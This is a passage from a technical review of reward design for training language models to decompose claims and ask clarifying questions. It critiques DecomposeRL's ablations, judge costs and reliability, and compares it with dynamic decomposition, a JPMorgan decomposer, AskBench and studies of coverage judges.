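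This explanation could be right, but it was devised after seeing the results of five single runs. At the 70% rate, about 325 of the 464 long claims should still have had labels, which makes an 8-point fall surprising. A simpler possibility is that CoverBench scores vary a lot from one training run to the next. Roy Dipta and colleagues acknowledge that repeated runs would help settle the matter but say they could not afford them.

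### Removing one reward at a time

To find out what each reward contributes, Roy Dipta and colleagues trained the policy five more times, leaving out a different reward each time. Changes from the full system are in points:

| Reward removed | In-domain average | CoverBench | LLM-AggreFact | Out-of-domain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | −0.1 | −8.6 | −0.9 | −4.8 |
| Coverage | −0.1 | −5.4 | −2.4 | −3.9 |
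| Diversity | −0.6 | −4.3 | −2.1 | −3.2 |
| Joint quality | −0.7 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −2.0 |
| Question count | −0.1 | −1.6 | −1.7 | −1.7 |

DecomposeRL concludes that necessity matters most for generalization and that the policy needs the full set of rewards out-of-domain. Each removal lowered both out-of-domain scores, which would be unlikely if none of the rewards mattered. But all five removals are compared with the same run of the full system, so if that run happened to go well, every removal would show a loss.

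The sizes of the losses are even less certain, because each setting had one run. The policy scored 53.9 on CoverBench without the necessity reward and 54.3 with all seven rewards and half the labels, and both runs averaged 65.0 out of domain. The half-label run used a weaker substitute for necessity on half its claims, but this probably doesn't explain its low CoverBench score, because the run with 10% of the labels used the substitute on nine claims in ten and scored 60.6.

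Changes unrelated to the rewards also had effects of this size. When Roy Dipta and colleagues drew the 5,464 training claims at random instead of selecting them for variety, the in-domain average fell by 1.5 points, more than when any reward was removed, and the CoverBench score fell by 4.3. Stopping after one pass over the claims instead of two barely changed the in-domain average but lowered the score by 3.9 points on CoverBench and 4.8 on LLM-AggreFact. They dismiss a difference of 0.4 on LLM-AggreFact as within the noise between runs, but don't say how large that noise is.

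Removing one reward at a time has the same weakness as the necessity reward. If two rewards encourage the same behavior, removing either one changes little. Coverage and necessity overlap heavily, because an answer's necessity score is 1 or ½ when the judge recovers the right verdict from all the answers, and 0 or −1 when it doesn't. A policy trained without the coverage reward is therefore still rewarded for making the verdict recoverable. The 0.1-point in-domain gain from coverage may be a poor guide to what would happen if both rewards were removed.

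The evidence for atomicity and answerability is even weaker. Roy Dipta and colleagues removed them only together with answer correctness, as parts of the joint reward. Correctness affects the verdict most directly, since a wrong answer can easily produce a wrong verdict, while a compound question with a correct answer usually does no harm. The whole loss of 0.7 and 2.0 points could therefore come from removing correctness. Three more runs, each fixing one of the three scores at 1, would begin to separate their effects.

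Another limitation is that all these figures measure verdicts. The paper includes example traces but doesn't count how many questions were atomic or answerable before and after training. The ablations therefore can't show whether the atomicity reward made questions more atomic, since it could do that without changing verdict accuracy, or could raise accuracy for some unrelated reason.

Finally, Roy Dipta and colleagues left format and verification out of the ablation because, they say, training collapses without either, as the policy loses its output format. For verification this is hard to square with the 10% run, which trained successfully although nine claims in ten had no verification reward. (The majority vote partly replaces it there.)

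### How many judgments a training run takes

The judge is the largest cost of training. A trace with *n* questions needs 4*n* + 1 judgments, so a trace with three questions needs 13, and the eight rollouts for one claim need 104. Two passes over 5,464 claims bring the total to 1,136,512. Roy Dipta and colleagues don't publish a count, so this one is calculated from their reward design and assumes three questions in every trace. With 2.63 questions, the average that GPT-5-mini wrote for the training claims, the total would be about 1.0 million.

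Stored replies reduce the number of calls that reach the judge, but the paper doesn't report by how much. Answerability and atomicity depend only on the question's wording and the claim or document, so when several rollouts for the Orwell claim contain "Who wrote *Animal Farm*?", the judge needs to assess it only once. Coverage and necessity depend on a whole list of answers, and two rollouts will rarely produce identical lists.

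The full run took 120 hours on two H100 GPUs, one for training and one for the judge, or 240 GPU-hours. Another appendix gives about 48 hours on four GPUs, which would be 192 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, 240 GPU-hours cost $720. The judge's half comes to about 0.03 cents per judgment before caching. None of this cost recurs when someone uses the trained policy, which verifies claims without the judge.

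### What people and commercial models charge

Participants who compared chatbot answers for *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* received $20 for judging 20 questions. At that rate, 1.1 million judgments would cost $1.1 million. Replacing DecomposeRL's judge with people would cost less, because a yes-or-no check takes much less time than comparing two chatbots over two turns. At the participants' hourly rate of about $35, a ten-second check would cost about 10 cents, and the total would be around $110,000.

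Even with that budget, people would be too slow. Each of the 5,464 training updates uses 16 traces, so people would have to make about 208 judgments before the next update could start.

The case for models as cheap annotators goes back to the early months of ChatGPT. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) had GPT-3.5 classify tweets and news articles, for instance by whether they were about content moderation. Each label cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the price of one from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Measured against labels from trained research assistants, the model was about 25 percentage points more accurate than those workers. GPT-4 was far more expensive at first. *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024) puts the September 2023 cost of labelling the sentences of one research abstract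 at $0.61, apparently for ten passes.

More recent prices depend mostly on the length of the judge's prompt and reply. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, paid about $0.001 per label for GPT-5.2 to decide whether a German TikTok comment was hostile to immigrants, and $0.083 per label for crowdworkers. Half of the comments had 14 words or fewer. *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026) estimates a higher price, $0.014, for GPT-4.1 to assess one turn of a conversation, with a prompt of about 3,000 tokens and a reply of about 400.

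| Judge or annotator | Task | Price per judgment | 1.1 million judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Short comment | $0.001 | $1,100 |
| GPT-4.1 | Long conversation turn | $0.014 | $16,000 |
| Crowdworker | Short comment | $0.083 | $94,000 |
| MT-Bench participant | Two answers over two turns | $1 | $1.1 million |

DecomposeRL's judgments would probably fall between the first two rows. Half of its main training documents have about 500 tokens or fewer, but some have nearly 10,000, and the judge has to reread the document for every answerability and correctness check. The GPT-5.2 price also includes OpenAI's batch discount, which is only for requests that can wait, so it wouldn't apply to a training run. At this volume, running an open model on a rented GPU looks cheaper, and it also ensures that nobody can change or withdraw the judge halfway through.

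Human evaluation costs much more when it requires expertise. *Metric Match* (2026) gives a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. LLM evaluation can also be much faster. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) cites a clinical study by Croxford and colleagues in which it took 96% less time than evaluation by human experts.

Price per label is a poor guide on its own, though, since cheap labels may be unreliable. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, used GPT-6 Astra to check whether an image supports a model's explanation of why it is or isn't persuasive. A judgment cost about $0.017 and took two seconds. They estimated that three people spending a minute each would cost $0.60, or 35 times as much. But the judge's kappa with the human majority was only 0.418, even after they had rewritten the guidelines, added examples and switched from GPT-5,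 which had scored 0.145. In most of the disagreements in a follow-up test, people accepted the explanation and the judge rejected it.

The opposite error can make cheap labels almost useless. *The RAT* (2026), a study of systems that retrieve documents to answer questions, found that GPT-4o-mini often approved results that people had rejected. Large volumes of its labels could not replace even a modest number of human ones. This matters more for training than for evaluation, because a researcher who knows a judge's error rate can correct an average score for it, while GRPO rewards whatever the judge approves, without correction.

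Human labels are, however, cheap enough to check a judge. At Hakimi and colleagues' price, three crowdworkers could each label 1,000 of DecomposeRL's questions as atomic or not for about $250, roughly a third of the assumed cost of one training run. Roy Dipta and colleagues report no such check of Qwen3-32B.

### Replacing the judge with small classifiers

Roy Dipta and colleagues also tested replacing Qwen3-32B with eight classifiers that need much less compute. The classifiers are built on ModernBERT-large, a model with about 400 million parameters that reads text and outputs a label instead of writing a reply. Five cover the atomicity checks, and the other three cover answerability, answer correctness and coverage. Necessity reuses the coverage classifier. They trained the classifiers on Qwen3-32B's verdicts from earlier runs, using between about 1,200 and 250,000 per task, with the most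 for coverage.

| | Qwen3-32B judge | Small classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 120 hours | 48 hours |
| H100 GPUs | 2 | 1 |
| GPU-hours | 240 | 48 |
| In-domain average | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| CoverBench | 62.5 | 61.0 |
| LLM-AggreFact | 77.0 | 76.4 |

Training the classifiers took another 24 GPU-hours but only has to be done once, so the first run uses 72 GPU-hours instead of 240, and each later run uses 48. These figures leave out the compute needed to run the large judge, which first has to produce the training labels. The classifiers therefore save compute for a team that plans many runs, but may not for a team that plans only one. The paper's figure of 3.2 billion parameters for the small judge is too high because it counts the 400-million-parameter model eight times. The eight classifiers share one copy of that model and differ only in small added components.

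The idea has a precedent in text classification. *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (2024) estimates that running a commercial model over 620,000 texts would cost $8,990, while having it label 1,000 texts and training a classifier on them would cost under $15.

A loss of 0.5 to 1.5 points is small next to the other variation in DecomposeRL's results. The out-of-domain average with the small judge, 68.7, is higher than in any of the five runs with a reward removed. But the experiment shows only that the classifiers copy Qwen3-32B well enough for this purpose. If Qwen3-32B accepts compound questions with the second fact in brackets, or always marks "Does the document mention…?" as answerable, the classifiers learn to do the same. They can also make mistakes of their own, especially on questions unlike those in the earlier runs, which a policy may well start to write during training.

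These mistakes may also be harder to notice. Qwen3-32B writes a short justification that a researcher can read before each verdict, while a classifier returns only the label and its probability. Hakimi and colleagues found that this probability can be misleading. When they trained classifiers on human labels, between 2% and 14% of the errors had a confidence above 0.90. The range was 11% to 30% with labels from GPT-5.2, and 21% to 39% with labels from the open model Qwen3.5. Someone who reviews only a classifier's low-confidence verdicts would therefore miss more of its errors if a language model had supplied the training labels.

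The best use of the small judge may be to repeat the ablations. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, running the full system and the five reduced versions once each takes about 1,440 GPU-hours, if every run uses as many as the full system's. With the small judge, all six could run five times each in 1,464 GPU-hours, including the time to train the classifiers. This would show how much CoverBench scores vary between identical runs, and whether the 8.6-point drop from removing necessity is more than noise.

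## Three other rewards for questions and decompositions

DecomposeRL's ablations can't show what its atomicity reward contributes. Other researchers have trained models to split claims or ask questions using quite different rewards. Their results give some idea of what a judge of atomicity or coverage adds and what happens without one.

### Dynamic decomposition: rewarding a verifier's confidence

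In many fact-checking systems, one model splits a claim and another, the verifier, checks the parts. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, leave both models unchanged and train only a policy with 4.73 million parameters, which decides whether to split a statement further. If it decides to split, a large language model divides the statement in two, and both halves join a queue. The process ends when the policy has decided not to split any of the remaining statements.

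Lu and colleagues define atomicity as information density:

$$\text{atomicity} = \log_2(\text{number of facts})$$

A statement with one fact has an atomicity of 0, one with two facts has 1, and one with four has 2, so a higher number means the statement is less atomic in the usual sense. Partly trivial fragments such as "String exists", from a sentence about a poetry collection called *The String*, have an atomicity of −1.

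The reward doesn't measure atomicity at all. The verifier assigns probabilities to "True" and "False", and the distance between them is its confidence:

$$\text{Conf}(c) = |P(\text{True} \mid c) - P(\text{False} \mid c)|$$

The reward for a split is the average confidence in the two halves minus the confidence in the original statement. Suppose the verifier gives a statement a 70% chance of being true and a 30% chance of being false, so its confidence is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If its confidence in the halves is 0.8 and 0.5, the reward is 0.65 − 0.4 = 0.25. The main advantage is that nobody has to label the halves. But the reward would be the same if the verifier were equally confident but wrong about both.

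The best level of atomicity depends on the verifier, because splitting a statement leaves less to check in each part but also removes context. "Owen has continued to compete since 2017" is hard to search for, while a longer statement about the surfer's head injury in Hawaii in 2015 includes a place, a year and a sport. A verifier that is good at finding evidence may do best with single facts, while another may need the extra context. With retrieved evidence, Llama 3 8B was most confident about single facts and an older Llama model about pairs of facts. Lu and colleagues also report a peak at four facts for a T5 model, but its confidence varied by only about 0.002 across all levels, so that peak means little.

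Before training, confidence correlated with accuracy at 0.88 across verifiers, data sources and levels of atomicity, which is a good reason to use it as a reward. The trained policy raised confidence. The table compares the policy with four fixed prompts for splitting claims. Its figures are averages, calculated from the published results, over claims with two or four facts and three ways of prompting the verifier.

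| Source of claims | Confidence, fixed prompts | Confidence, trained policy | Accuracy, fixed prompts | Accuracy, trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| ChatGPT | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

The average accuracy gain of 0.12 in the paper's abstract applies only to the claims from Perplexity. On the claims from ChatGPT, accuracy fell by about as much. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the policy can over-optimize confidence, and blame a weak verifier and harder claims. But they call the effect on ChatGPT's claims a negligible improvement, even though the policy was less accurate than all four prompts in five of the six settings.

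There may be a simpler explanation. A claim counts as true only if the verifier accepts every part. If the verifier wrongly rejects 10% of true statements, a true claim split into two parts will pass 81% of the time, and a true claim split into eight will pass 43% of the time. A policy that splits less will therefore reject fewer claims, which raises accuracy when most claims are true and lowers it when most are false. In one setting with ChatGPT's longer claims, all four fixed prompts had an accuracy of exactly 0.835, as they would if 83.5% of the claims were false and the verifier rejected every claim.

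### The JPMorgan decomposer: adding a checklist

A later rerun by Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, supports this explanation. Dynamic decomposition produced only 1.66 subclaims per text on average. On BingChat, a set of long chatbot responses, it accepted 94% of the supported responses but caught only 8% of the unsupported ones.

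Their own system, developed at JPMorgan, trains the model that does the splitting, Llama 3.1 8B. The model finds the verifiable part of a sentence, rewrites it to make sense by itself, notes relationships such as cause and time, and then lists the subclaims. It first learned to imitate about 13,700 examples written by a 405B model, and then trained with GRPO on 2,300 claims from Lu and colleagues' data. The reward is a sum of three scores between 0 and 1:

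$$R = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{ver}} + r_{\text{checklist}}$$

A rule computes the format score. For the verifier score, MiniCheck-7B estimates the probability that passages from Wikipedia support each subclaim. The geometric mean of these probabilities, $\bar{p}$, is then compared with the true label $\ell$, which is 1 for a supported sentence and 0 for an unsupported one:

$$r_{\text{ver}} = 1 - (\bar{p} - \ell)^2$$

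Confidence in the wrong verdict therefore lowers the reward, which it doesn't in dynamic decomposition. But the formula can also lower the reward when the policy isolates an error. Suppose the verifier gives a false sentence a 0.3 probability of being true, for a reward of 0.91. If the policy splits it into two true subclaims with probabilities of 0.9 and a false one with 0.3, the geometric mean is 0.62 and the reward falls to 0.61. This may partly explain why, in a run without the imitation stage or the checklist, the average number of subclaims on Perplexity's claims fell from 2.00 to 1.49.

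The checklist pushes the other way. Its judge is Llama 3.3 70B, which first decides whether a subclaim is a single sentence that makes one verifiable proposition. If not, the subclaim scores 0. Otherwise, its score is a weighted average of four further checks:

- whether someone could find the right evidence from the subclaim alone (0.40)
- whether it names people, events and relations explicitly (0.30)
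- whether it includes necessary qualifiers, such as a date (0.15)
- whether it avoids adding information (0.15)

The checklist score for the whole output is the geometric mean of its subclaims' scores, so one compound subclaim reduces it to zero. DecomposeRL penalizes a compound question much less.

Even this strict rule didn't eliminate compound subclaims. In one published example, the trained model left a sentence about a musician's work with four named colleagues as a single subclaim. In another, it did not split the claim that Howard Taylor attended the Royal College of Surgeons and received three high honors there. The evidence mentioned the honors and a fellowship but not attendance, and the verifier accepted the claim even though it was labeled unsupported. Either the judge accepted such sentences during training or the policy never fully learned the rule.

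The checklist also has no item for coverage, although Magomere and colleagues list it among the properties of a good decomposition. Leaving out a fact therefore doesn't lower the checklist score. If the claim is true and the fact is hard to confirm, leaving it out can raise the verifier score.

The main result is an average macro-F1 of 71.75% across six test sets. F1 combines precision and recall for one verdict, and macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts. FActScore and VeriScore in the table are earlier prompts for extracting facts.

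| Decomposer | Average F1 | Subclaims per text |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore prompt, 8B | 65.51 | 22.92 |
| Dynamic decomposition | 65.91 | 1.66 |
| JPMorgan prompt, untrained 8B | 69.17 | 7.75 |
| VeriScore prompt, 8B | 69.76 | 8.33 |
| JPMorgan prompt, untrained 405B | 71.07 | 8.71 |
| JPMorgan decomposer, trained 8B | 71.75 | 8.14 |

An 8B model that matches a 405B model is useful, but the 2.58-point gain over the untrained 8B model comes entirely from the four test sets that share a source with the training claims. Training lowered F1 by 1.3 points on FELM and 0.8 points on BingChat, the other two test sets. Dynamic decomposition ran with its original verifier, Llama 3 8B, which may explain part of its deficit.

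The paper reports 67.6% for dynamic decomposition on BingChat, the best result there, but macro-F1 can't exceed 56% when recall is 94% on one verdict and 8% on the other. At least some of the figures must use a different average, perhaps one weighted toward the more common verdict.

The ablation does isolate the checklist as a whole. All four versions below include the imitation stage.

| Rewards used | F1, Perplexity | F1, FELM | Subclaims, Perplexity | Subclaims, FELM |
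|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.55 | 66.39 | 2.28 | 5.01 |
| Format and verifier | 71.70 | 66.10 | 2.03 | 4.43 |
| Format and checklist | 69.90 | 67.50 | 2.28 | 4.97 |
| All three | 73.15 | 67.23 | 2.36 | 5.22 |

Adding the checklist to the other two rewards raised F1 by 1.45 points on Perplexity and 1.13 on FELM. The test sets contain 300 claims and 184 responses, so these gains amount to roughly four claims and two responses, and the paper doesn't report repeated runs. The change in the number of subclaims is easier to believe because it is in the expected direction on both sets. The checklist seems mainly to offset a verifier reward that favors coarse splits.

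Three of the paper's authors also rated subclaims from four systems without knowing which system produced them, and the JPMorgan decomposer did well on all five criteria. But they didn't rate a version trained without the checklist, so the checklist may not explain its ratings. The ablation also can't separate the effect of the one-proposition rule from the effects of the other four checks.

### AskBench: rewarding questions that reach listed items

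In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) train a model to ask a user for missing information before answering. To create the tasks, they have a language model remove details from a complete exam question and list what it removed. One question describes a 65-year-old man with diabetes, hypertension, acute chest pain and particular ECG findings. The shortened version mentions only a patient with chest pain and an ECG, and asks for the diagnosis. The list of removed details has four items: the patient's age, the medical history, the sudden onset and the details of the ECG.

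The policy is Qwen2.5-7B. A larger Qwen3 model plays the user, who reveals only what the policy asks for, and also acts as the judge. After each message it decides whether the policy has answered or asked a question, and marks which items on the list the question addresses. If the list has $m$ items and the latest question addresses $c_t$ of them, the reward before the final turn is:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} -2.0 & \text{if the policy answers instead of asking} \\ -0.8 & \text{if } c_t = 0 \\ 0.8 & \text{if } 0 < c_t < m \\ 1.0 & \text{if } c_t = m \end{cases}$$

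For the chest-pain case, some possible first messages would earn these rewards:

| First message | Items addressed | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| This is probably a heart attack. | (an answer) | −2.0 |
| Does the pain spread to the arm? | 0 of 4 | −0.8 |
| How old is the patient? | 1 of 4 | 0.8 |
| How old is the patient, is there any medical history, and did the pain start suddenly? | 3 of 4 | 0.8 |
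| The same question, plus what the ECG shows | 4 of 4 | 1.0 |

Suppose the policy first asks about age and medical history. It earns 0.8, and the simulated user replies that the patient is 65 and has diabetes and hypertension. The policy then asks whether the pain came on suddenly and what the ECG shows, which earns another 0.8. On the third and final turn, a correct diagnosis earns 1.0, a wrong one earns −1.0, and asking another question earns −2.0.

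The example shows some weaknesses in this reward. A doctor might ask whether the pain spreads to the arm, but the policy loses 0.8 for asking because that item isn't on the list. The reward also depends only on the latest message, so by the published formula the policy could ask about the patient's age twice and earn 0.8 both times. The highest-scoring question asks for everything at once, which DecomposeRL and the JPMorgan checklist penalize. Such a question suits a user who doesn't want to answer four separate messages, but it means that list coverage and atomicity can conflict.

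Training raised accuracy on the 400 shortened questions from 33.2% to 61.5%. The share of cases in which the policy resolved every listed item before answering rose from 21.4% to 67.9%. Better questions don't explain all of the accuracy gain, because accuracy also rose from 65.3% to 93.6% on complete medical questions, where the policy doesn't need to ask anything. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 56.7% of the shortened questions correctly but resolved the full list in 12.4% of cases, so many of the listed items evidently weren't needed to get the answer.

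A second set of tasks contains false premises, such as the claim that the diabetes drug metformin works by stimulating insulin secretion. For these tasks, the list contains the errors the model has to correct. The policy trained on them corrected all the errors in 89.4% of cases, but only 54.8% of its final answers were right. The policy trained on tasks with missing information corrected all the errors in 64.1% of cases and got 62.8% of the answers right. Zhao and colleagues write that accuracy consistently follows coverage, but here the policy with higher coverage was less accurate. The policy trained on false premises also asked at least one unnecessary question in 46.3% of the dialogues.

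The judges scored questions less reliably than answers. When Zhao and colleagues had three judges score the same 50 dialogues, each pair agreed on 96% to 98% of the final answers but on only 60% to 80% of the scores for earlier turns. Any reward that depends on whether a question "covers" something may be similarly unreliable, especially without a written list, which should make that decision easier.

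### Form, effect and lists compared

The three approaches can give opposite verdicts on the same question. For the earlier claim about Orwell's two novels and the Nobel Prize, suppose the list contains the author of each book and the outcome of the prize.

| Question | Form: is it atomic? | Effect: does the answer settle the claim? | List: items reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| In what year did *Animal Farm* appear? | Yes | No | 0 of 3 |
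| Who wrote *Nineteen Eighty-Four*? | Yes | No | 1 of 3 |
| Who wrote *Animal Farm*, and did that person win a Nobel Prize? | No | Yes | 2 of 3 |

DecomposeRL combines form and effect, as does the JPMorgan decomposer.

A form-based reward is the easiest to set up, because the judge needs only the text and its instructions. It can't detect an irrelevant question, and it depends completely on the judge's ability to recognize the property. For some properties, a general-purpose judge isn't good enough. *IntelliAsk* (2026), which trains a model to ask critical questions about research papers, found that leading commercial models predicted human ratings of such questions poorly and were expensive to run. It therefore trained a separate reward model on human annotations, which brings back much of the cost that LLM judges were supposed to avoid.

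An effect-based reward is harder to satisfy with well-formed but useless questions. It usually needs a correct answer for every training example, and dynamic decomposition shows what can go wrong without one. The reward also inherits the faults of the model that measures the effect, and a policy trained for one verifier may work less well with another. The JPMorgan decomposer passed a limited test of this, achieving higher balanced accuracy than the untrained 8B model on four of six test sets when paired with a verifier not used in its training.

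Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, apply the same idea to clarifying questions without using a judge. Their reward compares the probability of the correct answer $y^*$ with and without the user's reply $u$ in the conversation $h$:

$$\text{gain} = \log P(y^* \mid h, u) - \log P(y^* \mid h)$$

If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is log 3, or about 1.10. A frozen copy of the model calculates both probabilities, so the measure doesn't change as the policy learns. But the gain can't show when the model should ask, because a conversation without a question has no gain. Li and colleagues therefore add a bonus for asking about ambiguous requests and a penalty for asking about clear ones, so every training example also needs an ambiguity label. The trained 7B model asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous requests in their main test,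 but also on 26% of the clear ones.

List-based rewards show which items a policy missed, and the judge only has to match a question to an item. Li and colleagues object that writing a list for each example doesn't scale. Zhao and colleagues largely avoid that problem by having a language model write the lists, and in their audit of 50 shortened questions, the list was complete in 90% of cases. A greater limitation is that the model can list the missing details only because it removed them itself. A real user's vague request, or a claim that nobody has decomposed before, has no original to compare with.

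*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) gives a question an immediate reward for each listed piece of information it elicits, up to a cap. It also rewards the policy for what the question makes possible later. The method estimates this by continuing the conversation several times and averaging how well the final answers cover the required information, minus a penalty for each turn. This could reward a good opening question that elicits little by itself, but scoring each question requires several simulated conversations.

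## Direct tests of judges on atomicity, answerability and coverage

All these rewards assume that the judge can recognize the property it scores. The well-known studies of 2023 offer little support for that assumption, because their participants rated other things:

| What people rated | Study | Nearest of the three criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | G-Eval | None |
| Consistency with the source | G-Eval | None (it resembles answer correctness) |
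| Fluency | G-Eval | None |
| Relevance | G-Eval | Coverage |
| Overall preference | MT-Bench | None |

Even relevance is only a rough match for coverage. Unimportant material lowers a summary's relevance but doesn't affect its coverage. To rate relevance, a judge also has to decide what matters in an article, whereas with coverage the claim already states what needs checking.

Roy Dipta and colleagues don't compare Qwen3-32B's verdicts with human labels on any of the three criteria. They report that the atomicity checklist was more robust than a rating from 0 to 10, but give no figures. In one of their worked examples, the policy responded "I don't know" to a question that still got the highest possible joint score. DecomposeRL leaves out answer correctness for such replies, so a top score means the judge rated the question as both atomic and answerable. Either the policy overlooked an answer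 in the document or the judge was wrong to rate the question as answerable.

Other researchers have tested judges more directly, mostly on coverage.

### Coverage: which text the judge breaks down

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested four ways of prompting a judge to compare an answer with a reference answer. The judge had to call the answer supported, partially supported or unsupported, where "partially supported" includes answers that are correct but incomplete. The four prompts told the judge to do one of the following:

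- list the claims in the answer and look for each one in the reference
- apply a rubric that names correctness and completeness, without listing claims
- list the claims in the reference and look for each one in the answer
- list and check the claims in both

Zhang took 200 questions from each of three datasets and gave the judge two answers per question. One was an exact copy of the reference answer. For ASQA, whose questions are ambiguous and have several correct answers, the other contained about half of those answers. For QAMPARI, where the correct answer is a list, it contained half the list. For TruthfulQA, it was a false answer, typically a common misconception.

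The table shows how often three judges recognized the incomplete ASQA answers as only partially supported. The last column compares the total length of prompt and reply with the rubric's.

| What the judge lists | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims in the answer | 55.5% | 16% | 12.5% | 16–19% |
| Nothing (rubric only) | 70% | 46.5% | 45.5% | none |
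| Claims in both | 80% | 61% | 52% | 71–74% |
| Claims in the reference | 95% | 87% | 74.5% | 28–29% |

One ASQA example shows why the first prompt does so badly. The reference covers both the passage of the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution and its ratification, while the incomplete answer gives only the ratification date, December 6, 1865. A judge that lists the answer's claims finds the single claim in the reference and calls the answer supported, because nothing prompts it to check whether the answer mentions the amendment's passage. A judge that lists the reference's claims checks for both events and finds only one in the answer.

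In a smaller test with 50 ASQA answers, Zhang reworded the first prompt to ask explicitly for "factual accuracy and completeness", but Opus 4.6 still labeled only 78% of the answers correctly, compared with 88% to 94% for three versions of the rubric. Raising the reply length limit didn't close the gap either.

Checking both texts cost more than checking the reference alone and worked less well. Zhang doesn't explain this result. Perhaps a long list of verified claims makes the judge more likely to answer "supported", even when another list contains an omission.

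On TruthfulQA, where the bad answers are false rather than incomplete, listing the answer's claims was at least as accurate as the rubric for every judge, and about three percentage points more accurate for Gemini Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On QAMPARI, every prompt was at least 92% accurate, probably because a missing name is easy to notice when the judge compares two lists.

DecomposeRL's coverage judge works in the better direction, since its prompt tells it to list each part of the claim and then look for that part among the answers. The JPMorgan checklist ignores omissions, as Zhang's first prompt did. But Zhang didn't test Qwen3-32B, and even with the best prompt, the weakest judge missed a quarter of the incomplete answers.

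### When half an answer is enough

Zhang created the labels by rule, so the figures above measure how well judges detect a deliberate omission, not whether a person would object to it. To find out, Zhang personally labeled 60 of the answers, including ten of the incomplete ones from ASQA, and marked nine of those ten as supported. Zhang included the answer about the 13th Amendment among the nine, judging it correct, though not exhaustive.

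With these labels, the ranking of the prompts reversed. The prompt that lists the answer's claims gave 54 or 55 correct verdicts out of 60, the rubric gave 52 or 53, and the prompt that lists the reference's claims gave 50 to 52. These differences are tiny, and the labels come from one person, who also designed the experiment and may have seen the judges' verdicts. Still, the result is a reason for caution, because the same judge can look like the best or the worst depending on whether "supported" means correct or complete.

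A second test used answers that Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had written to 50 ASQA questions. The judges that listed the reference's claims accepted only 16% to 38% of the full answers as complete. Nobody checked whether these answers covered everything in the reference, so the judges may have been right. But in training, a judge this strict might reject all eight rollouts for a prompt, and the policy would then learn nothing from the coverage reward.

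DecomposeRL partly avoids this ambiguity because the policy loses its coverage reward for an omission only if the omission prevents the judge from reaching the right verdict on the claim.

### Ranking systems and judging single answers

Search researchers have tested coverage judges on a larger scale, with professional assessors. Since 2003, the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US standards institute NIST, has scored long answers by counting "nuggets", the individual facts a good answer should contain. In *The Great Nugget Recall*, Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) automated this method with GPT-4o and called the result AutoNuggetizer.

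GPT-4o first reads the relevant documents and builds a list of up to 30 nuggets. It marks each nugget as vital or merely "okay" and keeps the top 20. One of the questions was how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade, and a vital nugget for it was that they exchanged slaves for firearms. GPT-4o then reads each answer and decides whether it supports each nugget fully, partially or not at all. The main score counts only full support:

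$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{vital nuggets that the answer fully supports}}{\text{all vital nuggets}}$$

The researchers compared these scores with human ones for 45 systems entered in the 2024 competition. On 36 questions, NIST's assessors edited GPT-4o's draft nuggets and matched them to the answers by hand. The researchers averaged each system's scores over these questions and ranked the systems. The automatic and human rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.887, so if there are no ties, they ordered 94% of pairs of systems the same way. On 20 other questions, where the assessors wrote the nuggets from scratch, tau was 0.727.

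Agreement was lower for rankings of different systems' answers to a single question. In the test with edited nuggets, tau averaged only 0.490, which means that about 75% of pairs were ranked in the same order. Pradeep and colleagues conclude that the method is inadequate for diagnosing individual answers.

As with G-Eval, averaging explains the difference, because a judge's independent errors largely cancel out over 36 questions but not on a single one. GRPO compares single answers, so the tau of 0.887 for whole systems is the wrong figure to cite in support of a reward. The 0.490 is much more relevant, but it may still be optimistic because these answers came from dozens of systems instead of one policy.

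Much of the disagreement was about which facts belonged on the list. When GPT-4o used the human-edited nuggets and only had to match them to the answers, the average per-question tau rose from 0.490 to 0.662. Agreement on individual nuggets can be calculated from the published percentages. GPT-4o and the assessor agreed on whether an answer fully supported a nugget about 85% of the time (kappa 0.65). Most of GPT-4o's errors were failures to recognize full support. It recognized only 67% of the nuggets that the assessor had marked as fully supported, but when it reported full support, the assessor agreed in 88% of cases.

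*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar competition a year later, with longer questions, each divided into up to ten or so subtopics. An answer covers a subtopic if it fully supports at least one of its nuggets. Assessors and GPT-4.1 each matched the same nuggets to answers from 20 systems on 22 questions. GPT-4.1 gave every system a higher coverage score than the assessors did, by 12 percentage points on average, so the bias was in the opposite direction from the year before.

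GRPO would cancel a constant bonus, but this one ranged from 2 to 18 points. The assessors scored two systems almost equally, at 50% and 52%, while GPT-4.1 gave them 52% and 70%. GPT-4.1 also ranked the assessors' top system fourth. Its overall ranking was still fairly good, with a tau of about 0.79 across all 20 systems, calculated from the paper's rounded scores.

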